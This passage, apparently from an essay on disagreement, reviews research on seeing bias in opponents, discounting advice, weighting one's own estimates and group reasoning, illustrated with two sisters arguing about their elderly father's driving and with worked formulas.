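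People can't easily defend such an exception for their own political side. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined 51 experiments, with over 18,000 participants, that measured whether people rate the same information more favourably when it supports their politics than when it challenges them. American liberals and conservatives both did so, to about the same degree. This isn't quite a measure of unreasonableness, because participants may have been doubting a surprising study for the same reason that Anna was right to trust Ruth less, which was that Anna had good grounds to think Ruth's claim false. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who is in fact free of bias may hold firm against an opponent who isn't.

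### Models of trust over time

In *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro considered newspapers whose readers don't know how accurate they are. A reader reasonably judges a newspaper to be more accurate when its reports fit what she already believes, so newspapers that want a good reputation have a reason to slant their reports towards their readers' beliefs. This incentive is weaker if readers are likely to learn the truth from another source.

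Ruth is in a similar position. If she tells Anna that their father is unsafe, Anna's suspicion of her rises to 60 per cent, whereas saying he is safe would lower it to 5 per cent. Ruth therefore loses Anna's trust by being honest. If she softens her opinion to keep that trust, Anna will think they agree more than they do.

*Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, by Gentzkow, Michael Wong and Allen Zhang, models people who decide which sources to trust by comparing reports with their own reasoning or experience. It shows that a small bias in that reasoning can lead to large differences in whom people trust, and then in what they believe. If Anna's sense of older drivers is accurate, judging people the way she judges Ruth will lead her to trust those who are usually right, but if it is slightly off, she will trust people who make the same mistake and take their agreement as confirmation.

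Ing-Haw Cheng and Alice Hsiaw's model in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement* centres on the double use of evidence. People in the model use an expert's report to judge how credible the expert is, then use that new judgment to interpret the same report, as Anna did on the evening after the call. In the model, disagreement about experts' credibility produces disagreement about the facts, and first impressions of an expert have lasting effects.

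*Overconfidence and Prejudice* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2019) models someone who is completely rational except that he is certain he deserves more recognition than he does. He sees how much recognition he and others get, and knows that it depends on merit, luck and possibly discrimination for or against groups. He also gets some direct evidence about discrimination.

Suppose that a salesman's work merits a rating of 60, but he is certain that it merits 70. His firm treats sales and engineering, which compete with each other, exactly alike. His ratings average 60, which he has to explain somehow, and discrimination against the sales department is one explanation. In the long run, the amount of discrimination he comes to believe in is:

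overconfidence × (noise in the direct evidence) / (noise in the direct evidence + noise in his ratings)

If the two kinds of evidence are equally noisy, meaning that their random errors have the same variance, he concludes that the firm marks salespeople down by five points and engineers up by five. When he sees a saleswoman and an engineer who have both been fairly rated at 60, he decides that she deserves 65 and the engineer deserves 55. He started with no opinion about either group, but one mistake about himself has led him to overrate his own group and underrate the other.

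More accurate feedback makes this worse. If his ratings became four times less noisy, he could blame less on bad luck, and his estimate of the discrimination would rise from five points to eight. Better evidence about one kind of discrimination can also shift the belief to another kind. In an example from Heidhues and colleagues, a white man who learns that employers don't discriminate against men comes to believe more strongly that they discriminate against whites. In an extended version of the model, more precise information about other people's merits does help, and he might get it by knowing them personally.

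Members of the same group tend to agree with one another about this, and outsiders disagree. Heidhues and colleagues suggest that the salesman might then conclude that outsiders are unreasonable or poorly informed, as well as less deserving. They knew of no direct test of their prediction that more overconfident people show more of these biases. The model also assumes that no amount of evidence would change the salesman's opinion of himself, which is true of few people.

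### Disliked people and political opponents

If disagreement makes people look biased, the size of the bias blind spot should depend on whom people compare themselves with. Walker and colleagues tested several comparisons in *Everyone I Don't Like Is Biased* (2026). In their first experiment, people rated themselves as considerably less biased than both the average respondent and someone they knew and disliked, but not less biased than someone they knew and liked. This fits the earlier finding that Stanford students thought a parent was about as biased as they were.

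The other two experiments compared Democrats and Republicans. People thought themselves somewhat less biased than members of their own party and much less biased than their political opponents. We would expect this from both Kelly's account and the calculation above, because opponents disagree with us often and in a consistent direction.

The first experiment fits less well, because its participants chose someone they disliked, not someone they disagreed with. In all three experiments, how warmly people felt about the other person statistically accounted for the effect of whom they were judging, so dislike may make people see bias even without a disagreement to infer it from. But it is hard to tell which comes first, since people may dislike an acquaintance because they have argued with him for years or because they already think him unfair. A clearer test would ask people about friends who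 disagree with them and enemies who agree. Anna would be a good case, since she loves her sister Ruth but thinks her wrong.

### From suspicion to conflict

People who suspect an opponent of bias can respond in ways that make them look biased too. In *When Disagreement Gets Ugly* (2008), Kathleen Kennedy and Emily Pronin found that people saw those who disagreed with them as biased, and the more bias they saw, the more they favoured confrontation over cooperation. To test whether the suspicion was a cause, the researchers prompted some people to see an opponent as biased, and these people responded with more hostility. Other people then judged those who responded this way to be more biased and less worthy of cooperation.

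Kennedy and Pronin call the result a spiral. Each person sees bias in the other and therefore acts more aggressively, which the other takes as a sign of bias. Their experiments tested the steps separately, so they are better evidence that each step occurs than that the cycle repeats many times in ordinary quarrels. *Humans' Bias Blind Spot and Its Societal Significance*, a later review by Pronin and a colleague, likewise concludes that the blind spot fuels misunderstanding and conflict between people.

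The spiral involves a mistake that is hard for either person to notice. Suppose Anna tells Ruth that working on the trauma ward has warped her judgement, and Ruth loses her temper. Anna thinks biased people are twice as likely as fair ones to get angry when someone questions them, so she raises her suspicion that Ruth is biased from 60 to 75 per cent. That would be right if Ruth had lost her temper over a polite question about the accident figures. But a fair-minded nurse might be just as likely as a biased one to lose her temper if her sister told her that her job had warped her judgement. In that case Ruth's anger is not evidence either way, and Anna's suspicion should have stayed at 60 per cent.

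## What is lost when each person gives extra weight to their own opinion

If Anna suspects that Ruth is biased, she has a reason to give Ruth's estimate less weight than her own. But people also favour their own estimates over those of strangers they have no quarrel with. Psychologists have measured how strong this preference is, and simple algebra shows how much accuracy people lose as a result.

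In a typical experiment, a person estimates a number, sees someone else's estimate and then has a chance to revise. The usual measure of how far she moves is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight of advice is 0 if a person ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it completely. With only one adviser, her self-weight is 1 minus the weight of advice.

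One of the questions in *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) is when the Suez Canal opened. Suppose a student answers 1905, learns that someone else said 1830, and settles on 1885. She moves 20 of the 75 years toward the other answer, so her weight of advice is 0.27. The canal opened in 1869, so her error falls from 36 years to 16. If she had averaged the two answers, she would have been off by less than two years.

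Averaging works so well here because one guess was too late and the other too early, so their errors cancel. If both had been too late, the average would have been more accurate than one guess and less accurate than the other. Since people rarely know which guess is better, they usually risk little by averaging.

### How far people move towards advice

Yaniv's 30 students answered 15 such questions and earned a small payment for each accurate final answer. The advice came from other students, who were slightly more accurate on average. Students gave the advice a mean weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 gave it less than half the weight. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) had already found that people discount advice, and that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one.

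Many later experiments have found the same thing, though usually with a smaller discount than Yaniv's. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 data sets from 17,296 people and found that they gave advice an average weight of 0.39. The true figure may be lower, because studies that found low weights appear to have gone unpublished. People gave a weight of 0.48 to advisers whose descriptions made them sound good, 0.37 to those described neutrally and 0.32 to those who sounded poor. Age, sex and living in a more individualistic country made no detectable difference, although very few studies included children or people over 65.

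In 111 of the 129 data sets, people received the advice through a computer, and they met the adviser face to face in only two. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about how people treat advice from someone close to them, such as a sister. In one of the better-known studies of real pairs, from 2011, Julia Minson, Varda Liberman and Lee Ross found that partners who exchanged estimates also favoured their own. The pairs were more accurate when they had to agree on a joint answer, which made it harder for partners to ignore each other.

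An average weight can also hide what people do on each question. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick showed in 2009 that people often choose one of the two estimates, usually their own, instead of combining them. In Yaniv's experiment, people gave the advice a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 in only 20 per cent of their answers. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a newer meta-analysis by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, covered over 100,000 judgements from 49 studies. It found that compromise was the most common response overall, though in some studies people rejected the advice outright more often than they compromised. They seldom adopted it completely.

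### Why people favour their own estimate

Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own estimate but not the reasons for the other person's. If so, the discount is fairly sensible. This explanation also fits his finding that students who knew more about the subject gave advice less weight (0.20, against 0.33 for those who knew less), since they presumably had more reasons for their own estimates.

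In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested whether people favour their own answers because they remember the reasons for them. They asked people to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, then showed them their answers again alongside another person's. For some countries, they secretly swapped the labels. Someone who had answered 82 for one country and 68 for another might read that she had said 68 for the first and that somebody else had said 82. If the explanation is right, she should prefer the "advice", which was really her own answer.

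Most people did not notice the swap, and they stayed closer to the number labelled as their own. In the second of the four experiments, they gave the supposed advice a weight of 0.26, compared with 0.20 on questions without a swap. The other experiments gave similar results, with weights between 0.22 and 0.39 after a swap.

So people can favour an answer just because they think it is theirs, though they might still have invented new reasons for it on the spot. To test this, Trouche and colleagues asked people in the last experiment to answer as quickly as possible, and the discount did not shrink. But these people took 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 seconds in an earlier experiment, and answering about a second faster may not stop anyone from thinking of a reason. Few people have elaborate reasons for a guess about life expectancy, but Anna has many for her opinion of her father's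 driving, and they may well add to the discount.

People may also give their own opinion extra weight because they think they judge better than their advisers. Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, compared this explanation with Yaniv's and found that neither fully accounted for the extra weight. People often ignored advice when they revised their own estimate, but averaged when they combined two other people's estimates, even with the same feedback about how accurate everyone had been. They therefore seem to understand averaging, at least when neither estimate is theirs. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) found that people weighted opinions more equally, and became more accurate, when they took another person's perspective.

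The clearest evidence that people can give extra weight to their own opinion without thinking themselves better comes from *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026). In the first experiment, 46 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, saw a computer adviser's answer, revised their own and then learned the truth. They worked with seven advisers in turn, which were on average as accurate as the participants. Afterwards, people estimated that 55 per cent of their own first answers and 56 per cent of the advisers' had been accurate, yet they had given the advice a weight of only 0.36. In a second experiment, the researchers told 43 people beforehand how accurate they and each adviser were, and the weight was 0.35.

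These people gave their own opinion extra weight even though they didn't believe they were better judges. Perhaps they thought they happened to be right *this time*. In the first experiment, they rated their confidence after each answer. It averaged 69 per cent, but only 46 per cent of the answers were accurate. The more overconfident people were, the more they discounted advice. Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, also found that people discounted advice more when they were confident in their own estimate and had little trust in the adviser. Anna could sincerely say that Ruth's judgement is generally as good as her own and still side with herself in every argument.

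Disagreement may also reduce people's trust in the adviser, as it did when Anna heard that Ruth thought their father unsafe. In Yaniv's second experiment, the weight that more knowledgeable students gave to advice fell from 0.33 when the advice was close to their own estimate to 0.17 when it was far from it. Less knowledgeable students did not show this pattern. *Social information use and social information waste*, a review of research on five kinds of task, points out that this explanation doesn't account for why someone should think herself more reliable than a randomly chosen person on a subject that neither knows much about.

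Some researchers defend the habit. Trouche and colleagues suggest that people evolved to discount what others tell them by default, because other people's interests rarely match their own exactly. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that people in these experiments would earn more if they took more advice, but that trusting too much can do them great harm in everyday life. This could explain why people bring the habit into the laboratory. The defence is weaker for people who have watched an adviser get the answers right and still ignore the advice.

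### What the extra weight costs each person

Suppose that *n* people estimate the same number. Their errors are independent and have the same variance, which here means the average squared error, since nobody leans systematically high or low. Each person then revises by giving a weight of *w* to her own first estimate and dividing the remaining 1 − *w* equally among the others. Multiplying an estimate by a weight multiplies its variance by the square of that weight, and the average of the other *n* − 1 people has 1/(*n* − 1) of one person's variance. As a share of the original, the variance of her final error is therefore:

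*w*² + (1 − *w*)² / (*n* − 1)

This is smallest when everyone counts equally, so that *w* = 1/*n*. Here are the results for a pair and for a group of ten:

| Self-weight | Two people | Ten people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 0.61 (the average in Bailey's meta-analysis) | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Best possible | 0.50 | 0.10 |

In a pair, someone with the average self-weight loses almost nothing. For a self-weight of 0.73, the formula predicts that the typical error (the square root of the variance) will fall by about 22 per cent. This is close to Yaniv's result, in which his students' average error fell by 20 per cent, from 56 years to 45. Yaniv calculated that giving the advice 0.17 more weight every time would have reduced their errors by only another 3 to 5 per cent. He concluded that considering a second opinion matters more than weighting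 it exactly.

The loss is much greater in a group of ten. With a self-weight of 0.7, a person's typical error falls to 71 per cent of what it was, when it could have fallen to 32 per cent. To get the full benefit, she would have to give her own opinion the same weight as each of the other nine. People don't seem to do this. Yaniv (2012) cites experiments in which people gave other people's opinions about the same total weight whether they saw two, four or eight of them. Yet people do think group size matters, since participants in *Are We Wise About the Wisdom of Crowds?* (Mannes, 2009) rated larger groups as more accurate than smaller ones.

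People can gain less than the table shows if their errors are not independent. Suppose half of the variance comes from a mistake that all ten people share because they read the same misleading newspaper article. Averaging can't reduce that half. A self-weight of 0.7 would then leave 75 per cent of the original variance, and the best possible weighting would leave 55 per cent.

The table understates the loss in one respect, because its figures apply only if people compromise every time. Someone who keeps her own estimate on 61 per cent of questions and copies the adviser's on the rest also has an average self-weight of 0.61. But if she and the adviser are equally accurate and she chooses without regard to who is right, her error variance stays at 1.00. She gains nothing from the second opinion, while someone who gives her own estimate a weight of 0.61 every time cuts the variance almost in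 half.

Choosing one estimate can be a good strategy if one person is a much better judge than the other. According to *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, whether it is better than averaging depends, in Soll and Larrick's model, on how much the two people differ in ability, how likely they are to detect the difference, and how much their estimates rest on the same information. If the errors are independent and Anna's have a variance of 1 while Ruth's have a variance of *r*, the average of their estimates has a variance of (1 + *r*)/4. This is more than 1 only if *r* is more than 3. Even if Anna knew she was the better judge, she should prefer the average to her own estimate unless Ruth's typical error was more than about 1.7 times as large as hers.

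The loss can be large when the adviser is clearly better. One of Zonca's advisers was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant it was advising. Its advice raised people's accuracy by 16 points in the first experiment and 17 in the second, but they finished 6 and 4 points below the adviser. Even when the researchers had told them how good the adviser was, they did worse than if they had copied its answer every time.

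### Why the group's average can stay the same

The individual losses do not necessarily make the group's average worse. Anna put the risk of an accident at 2 per cent and Ruth put it at 10. Each gave her own estimate a weight of 0.8 and the other's 0.2, so they ended at 3.6 and 8.4. Their average was 6 per cent both before and after they talked.

The same is true of a group of any size if everyone gives their own estimate the same weight, *w*, and divides the rest equally among the others. In a group of *n* people, each first estimate then has a weight of *w* in its owner's final estimate and (1 − *w*)/(*n* − 1) in each of the other *n* − 1. These weights add up to 1, so every first estimate counts exactly as much in the average of the final estimates as in the average of the first ones. If the sisters' doctor averaged their final figures, he would get the same result however stubborn they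 had been, as long as they were equally stubborn.

The group's average changes when some people are more stubborn than others. If Anna's self-weight is 0.9 and Ruth's is 0.5, Anna ends at 2.8 per cent and Ruth at 6, and the average falls to 4.4. They would get the same figure by giving Anna's first estimate 70 per cent of the weight and Ruth's 30.

If their errors are independent, giving Anna's opinion 70% of the weight and Ruth's 30% produces a more accurate average than equal weights when Ruth's error variance is more than one and a half times Anna's. If they are equally accurate, the 70–30 split raises the variance of the average from 0.50 to 0.58 of either person's error variance. Unequal stubbornness therefore makes the group's average less accurate when it is unrelated to people's accuracy, and does more harm when the less accurate people are the more stubborn ones.

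### What happens over several rounds

People who disagree usually talk more than once. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a model in which people repeatedly replace their estimate with a weighted average of everyone's current estimates, using the same weights each time. If everyone has the same self-weight *w* and treats the others alike, each round multiplies the differences between them by:

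*w* − (1 − *w*) / (*n* − 1)

When two people each have a self-weight of 0.8, each round leaves 0.6 of the gap between them. The sisters' gap would shrink from 8 points to 4.8, then to 2.9 and 1.7, and would take five rounds to fall below one point. With a self-weight of 0.6, it would take two. In both cases they would converge on 6 per cent, so the extra weight delays their agreement but doesn't change what they agree on.

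Unequal self-weights matter more with each round. In the long run, a person's influence in this model is proportional to 1/(1 − *w*), so Anna, at 0.9, would have five times as much influence as Ruth, at 0.5. Anna's share of the weight would rise from 70 per cent after one round to 83 per cent in the end, and the sisters would agree on a risk of about 3.3 per cent. A person who never moves would eventually bring everyone else round to her own view, however wrong.

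Real people may not keep the same weights. Ruth might notice that Anna hardly ever moves and stop moving herself, or the two might stop talking. The model is most useful for showing what averaging alone would do, so that researchers can tell when a discussion has had an effect beyond that.

### Experiments with groups

In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues published an experiment in which 144 students in Zurich answered each factual question five times. Some saw other people's answers between attempts. Their estimates grew more alike, and they became more confident, but the group's combined answer did not improve. The study became well known as evidence that social influence undermines the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of a group's average to be more accurate than most of its members' estimates.

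DeGroot's model predicts much the same result if people have similar self-weights, and it is better news for the individuals than it sounds. For any set of estimates:

average squared error of the individuals = squared error of their average + variance of their estimates

If the true risk that the sisters' father will have an accident is 5 per cent, their first estimates have an average squared error of 17 (1 + 16). After they revise, it is 6.8 (1 + 5.8). The average of their estimates is as wrong as before, but the sisters are closer to the truth because they are closer to each other. Lorenz and colleagues warned that people may take their growing agreement as a sign that the group has found the answer.

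Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola reported a more hopeful result in 2017. They put people in online networks where each person could see a few others' estimates. When everyone had the same number of connections, the group's average became more accurate after people revised their estimates, because those further from the truth tended to revise more. This gave the more accurate people more influence. In networks with one person at the centre, the group moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate.

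In these experiments people exchanged only numbers. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) also studied conversation, with 5,180 people at a public event in Buenos Aires. The participants first answered questions alone, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is, then discussed some of them in groups of five and agreed on answers. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the thousands of initial individual answers. This should not have happened if each group had merely averaged its members' figures.

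The groups may have improved by exchanging useful reasons, but they could also have improved by giving less weight to wild guesses. Ioannou, Madirolas and colleagues (2018), in *Adolescents show collective intelligence which can be driven by a geometric mean*, found signs of the second explanation when pupils as young as 11 worked in threes to estimate the number of sweets in a jar. Their agreed answers were closest to the *geometric mean* of their first guesses, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product. For guesses of 50, 60 and 200, the ordinary average is 103, but the geometric mean is 84, because the high guess has less effect. Discussion reduced the pupils' errors, but their agreed answers were no more accurate than the geometric mean of their first guesses.

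The same experiment suggests that people lose some of the benefit once they no longer have to agree. Of the 147 pupils, 96 were closer to the truth with the group's answer than with their own first guess. When they then answered individually again, only 76 were closer than they had been at the start.

Part of the improvement after a discussion may come from having more time to think, which people can do alone. *Deliberation in Guesstimation* (Salikutluk and Jäkel, 2025) found that people working alone improved on their gut feeling when they had eight minutes to think about the problem and look things up. A fair test of group discussion should therefore compare groups with individuals who have the same time to think again.

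### Whether confidence follows accuracy

A discussion can improve on a plain average of everyone's opinions only if the members who know more have more influence. Group members usually can't see who knows more, so they often go by confidence. *Making better decisions in groups* (Bang and Frith, 2017) describes confidence as a useful but sometimes misleading sign of reliability.

Ike Silver, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock studied 969 face-to-face discussions in a 2021 paper. Nearly all participants expected discussion to make their estimates more accurate, but the results were mixed. Discussion was more likely to help when confidence was *calibrated* within the group, meaning that the more accurate members were also more confident. Salikutluk and Jäkel, summarizing this research, add that the more knowledgeable members need to contribute more to the group's answer.

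Confidence has to be quite a good guide before it is worth following. Suppose the better sister's error variance is 1 and the other's is 2, and they give 70 per cent of the weight to whoever sounds surer. If the surer sister is the better judge, the variance of their joint estimate is:

(0.7² × 1) + (0.3² × 2) = 0.67

If the surer sister is the worse judge, it is:

(0.7² × 2) + (0.3² × 1) = 1.07

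Equal weights would give 0.75. Giving the surer sister's opinion the extra weight does better than this on average only if she is the better judge more than 80 per cent of the time. If the sisters differed more in ability, with one variance four times the other, 67 per cent would be enough.

Confidence is likely to be a worse guide to who is right when people think themselves unusually objective. If Anna and Ruth are both sure of themselves because each feels that she just sees how their father drives, their confidence doesn't show which of them is right. Bang and Frith think open discussion can help, because people who hear the arguments for an opinion can judge the evidence behind it instead of relying on how confidently someone states it.

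### Pairs who treat each other too equally

Other experiments have found that partners share influence too equally. In 2015 Ali Mahmoodi and colleagues reported on pairs in Denmark, Iran and China who made visual judgements together. When partners disagreed, one of them had to decide for both. People gave their partner's opinion nearly the same weight as their own, even when one was clearly better at the task, so the better partners gave their own opinions too little weight and the worse partners too much. Neither feedback about their scores nor payment for accuracy eliminated this equality bias.

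Giving two people's estimates equal weight can lose a lot of accuracy when one person is more accurate than the other. If one person's error variance is 1 and the other's is 4, an equal average of their estimates has a variance of 1.25, so the more accurate person would do better alone. The best weighting, 80 per cent for the more accurate person and 20 per cent for the other, reduces the variance to 0.80. Mahmoodi's pairs chose between two answers and did not average numbers, so these figures only illustrate the kind of loss they suffered.

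Mahmoodi's participants were in a different situation from people in the research on advice, which may explain why the findings seem to conflict. They were deciding on behalf of a partner who was taking part with them, and may have wanted to be polite, avoid blame or give everyone a say. People who revise a private estimate after seeing a stranger's number have no such obligations. Zonca and colleagues used artificial advisers to remove these social motives, and their participants favoured their own judgements.

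In both lines of research, people respond too weakly to differences in ability. Zonca's participants gave better advisers more weight, but the difference was much smaller than it should have been. They also gave more weight to advisers who were generally more confident, even when those advisers were no more accurate. If Ruth does know more about older drivers, Anna could therefore give her opinion too little weight in either setting. Alone with Ruth's figure, she would probably move too little towards it, and at a family meeting she might insist that they meet halfway.

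## Discussion of problems that an argument can settle

People who exchange only estimates can do no better than weigh them well, but if they exchange reasons, one person can sometimes show the others that her answer is right. This works best with a *demonstrable problem*, one whose right answer most people can recognize once it is explained. Logic puzzles are demonstrable problems, and groups have made some very large gains on them. Whether Anna and Ruth's father should drive is not a demonstrable problem, because no argument will prove that he is safe.

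### The Wason selection task

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the main test case in the 1960s. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. Someone claims that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards do you have to turn over to find out whether this is true?

Most people choose the E alone, or the E and the 4. The right answer is the E and the 7. Only a card with a vowel and an odd number would make the claim false, so you need to turn over just the cards that could have both:

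| Card | What would make the claim false | Turn it over? |
|---|---|---|
| E | An odd number on the back | Yes |
| K | Nothing, because the claim is only about vowels | No |
| 4 | Nothing, because any letter may go with an even number | No |
| 7 | A vowel on the back | Yes |

In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave a version of this task to 143 American students. About 9 per cent of the 32 who worked alone solved it, compared with 75 per cent of the 20 groups of five or six. Later experiments found smaller gains, from 9 to 50 per cent in one and from 20 to 63 per cent in another.

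A group could succeed just because one member already knew the answer. If one person in ten can solve the puzzle, and a solver always persuades the rest, the share of five-person groups that succeed should be:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent

If one member who could solve the puzzle alone were always enough to persuade the rest, 47 per cent of groups of six would be expected to solve it. Moshman and Geil's groups did better than this, which suggests that some of them worked out an answer that no member had at the start. But only 32 people were tested alone, so the individual success rate is a rough estimate. If the true rate were 20 per cent, one persuasive solver per group would be enough to explain nearly all of the groups' success.

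### Whether arguments or confidence carry the group

The person with the right answer may also persuade the others by sounding sure of it. In 1997 Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek asked pairs to solve easy maths problems. Pairs adopted the more confident partner's answer in all 24 cases where it was right and in 7 of the 12 where it was wrong, though in some of those 7 the other partner may have been wrong too.

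Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tried to separate the influence of arguments from that of confidence. In their first experiment, which removed the signs of confidence, 42 students in Paris solved three short puzzles. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

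After each puzzle, the students read a printed argument that another student had given. When they had the wrong answer and read an argument for the right one, they switched in 18 of 40 cases. When they had the right answer and read an argument for the wrong one, they switched in none of 35 cases.

The next experiment used a harder puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her. Most people say that it is impossible to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

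Of 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer to a puzzle, 39 per cent changed their minds after reading one argument for the right one. The more confident half were no less likely to change their minds than the less confident half (42 against 36 per cent). Some people were given a version of the puzzle in which the same argument was invalid, and only one person in 26 was persuaded by it. So people were following the logic, not just responding to an argument that sounded clever.

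Because a confident person has more ways to impress face to face, Trouche and colleagues gave the puzzle about Linda to students in Switzerland, who answered it alone and then in groups of three to five. The share with the right answer rose from 22 per cent alone to 63 per cent in groups. All 11 groups in which at least one member had solved it alone adopted the right answer, although the most confident member had been wrong in four of them. Three other groups found the right answer even though no member had started with it. Afterwards, 39 per cent of the students solved two new puzzles of the same kind on their own, so many of them had learned more than the answer to the first puzzle.

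The record of 11 out of 11 leaves out one group that had a solver but gave a different answer. Its members pointed out that widowers and people in civil partnerships may be neither "married" nor "not married". The researchers thought this was a defensible reading of the question and excluded the group.

Ten-year-olds did nearly as well on two arithmetic problems. Of 15 groups in which a child had the right answer, 14 adopted it. They did worse on a third problem, about a stamp collector, which the researchers based on an older puzzle about a horse trader. In that puzzle, a man buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it again for $90. He has paid $140 and received $160, so he has made $20. The tempting wrong answer is $10, which comes from thinking that he lost $10 when he bought the horse back.

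Only 8 of 13 groups adopted a solver's answer to the stamp problem, and confidence mattered more. Trouche and colleagues suggest that some children understood the problem but found it hard to contradict a confident classmate. Pairs of adults had shown the same weakness on the horse problem in 1967. So even when an answer can be proved, the person who has it may fail to prove it to the others.

Groups can also fail because they lack a concept they need. In a 1993 study, Iris Levin and Sara Druyan gave children a physics problem that depended on the difference between ordinary speed and speed of rotation. Discussion made their answers worse. As Trouche and colleagues point out, the children who were wrong may have had the more sensible arguments, given what they knew about physics.

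### The argumentative theory of reasoning

It seems odd that people who reason so badly alone recognise a good argument as soon as someone else gives it. To explain this, Mercier and Sperber (2011) propose in *Why do humans reason?* that the main function of reasoning is social, and that people reason to find arguments that will persuade others and to judge the arguments others give them. Psychologists had usually seen reasoning as a way for a person to improve her own beliefs and decisions.

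On this view, we would expect people to show *myside bias*, finding and favouring reasons for what they already believe. Someone who wants to persuade her sister has little use for reasons on the other side. She can also start with a weak argument, because her sister's objections will show her which parts need more work. But she needs to be strict with her sister's arguments, since accepting a bad one could mislead her. Mercier and Heintz (2013), in *Scientists' Argumentative Reasoning*, apply the same account to science, arguing that researchers check their own reasons only cursorily but can judge other people's well.

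If this is right, people who disagree can give each other's reasons the scrutiny they don't give their own. Mercier and Landemore conclude that groups should reason better than individuals when their members hold different opinions. This would also explain why the naive realist's complaint is often half true. Anna is right that Ruth is careless with her reasons, but each of them is careless with her own reasons and well placed to notice when the other is.

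Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument, but replies that it has since taken on other functions. The evidence on discussion doesn't settle this. The practical advice doesn't depend on the answer, because people could be lax with their own arguments and strict with other people's regardless of why reasoning evolved.

A more pressing worry is that people might dismiss a good argument because they distrust the person who gives it. Mercier and Sperber (2019) expect distrust to affect how hard people try to understand an argument, but not how they judge it once they have made the effort. A mathematical proof, for example, is just as convincing when an untrustworthy person presents it. Mercier and Sperber report an experiment in which people read equally strong arguments from highly trusted or highly distrusted sources,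 and the source did not seem to affect how they judged the arguments.

This is encouraging for Anna, who suspects Ruth of bias, but it applies only to arguments she can check for herself. The puzzle about Linda contains everything she needs to solve it. But if Ruth says that drivers of their father's age often brake too late, Anna has to decide whether to believe her, so it matters whether Ruth has chosen her evidence fairly.

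### Judging one's own argument as someone else's

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tricked people into judging their own arguments as if they were someone else's. They did this to rule out the possibility that people are stricter with other people's arguments only because those arguments are worse.

The researchers gave 237 Americans five logic problems. For example, if a shop sells apples and none of them are organic, it follows that some of the shop's fruit is not organic, but it does not follow that none of the fruit is organic. Participants chose an answer to each problem and wrote down their reason. They then saw each problem again, with their own answer and another participant's different answer and argument, and could change their minds.

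On the fourth problem, the researchers showed each person an answer she had not given as if it were her own, and presented her real answer and argument as the other participant's. The false reminder showed the right answer if she had been wrong, and a common wrong answer if she had been right.

When the researchers later explained the trick, 53 per cent of people said that they had noticed it. The results for the others were:

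| Their original answer | People | Rejected their own argument |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 64 | 42 (66 per cent) |
| Right | 44 | 18 (41 per cent) |
| All | 108 | 60 (56 per cent) |

More than half of these people rejected an argument that they had thought good enough to write a few minutes earlier. They rejected bad arguments more often than good ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart.

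The 56 per cent is weaker evidence of strictness than it seems, because people only had to stick with the answer they thought was theirs to reject the argument. In the experiments on advice, people stayed closer to a number just because it was labelled as theirs. The same loyalty could explain some of the rejections here, including those by the 41 per cent of people who had first answered correctly and then rejected a sound argument.

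Loyalty could even have improved people's answers. The share with the right answer rose from 41 to about 63 per cent, but the false reminders had given the right answer to everyone who was wrong, and they were the majority. If people had rejected arguments 56 per cent of the time whether they were good or bad, the share would still have risen to 51 per cent:

(64 × 0.56 + 44 × 0.44) / 108 ≈ 0.51

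So almost half of the improvement could have come from the design of the experiment. The difference between 66 and 41 per cent is better evidence, because an indiscriminate preference for one's own answer would not produce it.

Another problem is that about half of the participants noticed the switch and had to be left out. They tended to be better at the problems. Of those who had answered correctly, 64 per cent noticed, compared with 41 per cent of those who had not. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* mentions the sceptical view that the rest were not paying much attention. Some probably weren't, but inattention doesn't easily explain why they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones. Many who claimed to have noticed may not have, since only 32 per cent of them could say which problem the researchers had altered. The result still covers only the less observant half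 of the sample, and better reasoners may be less lax with their own arguments.

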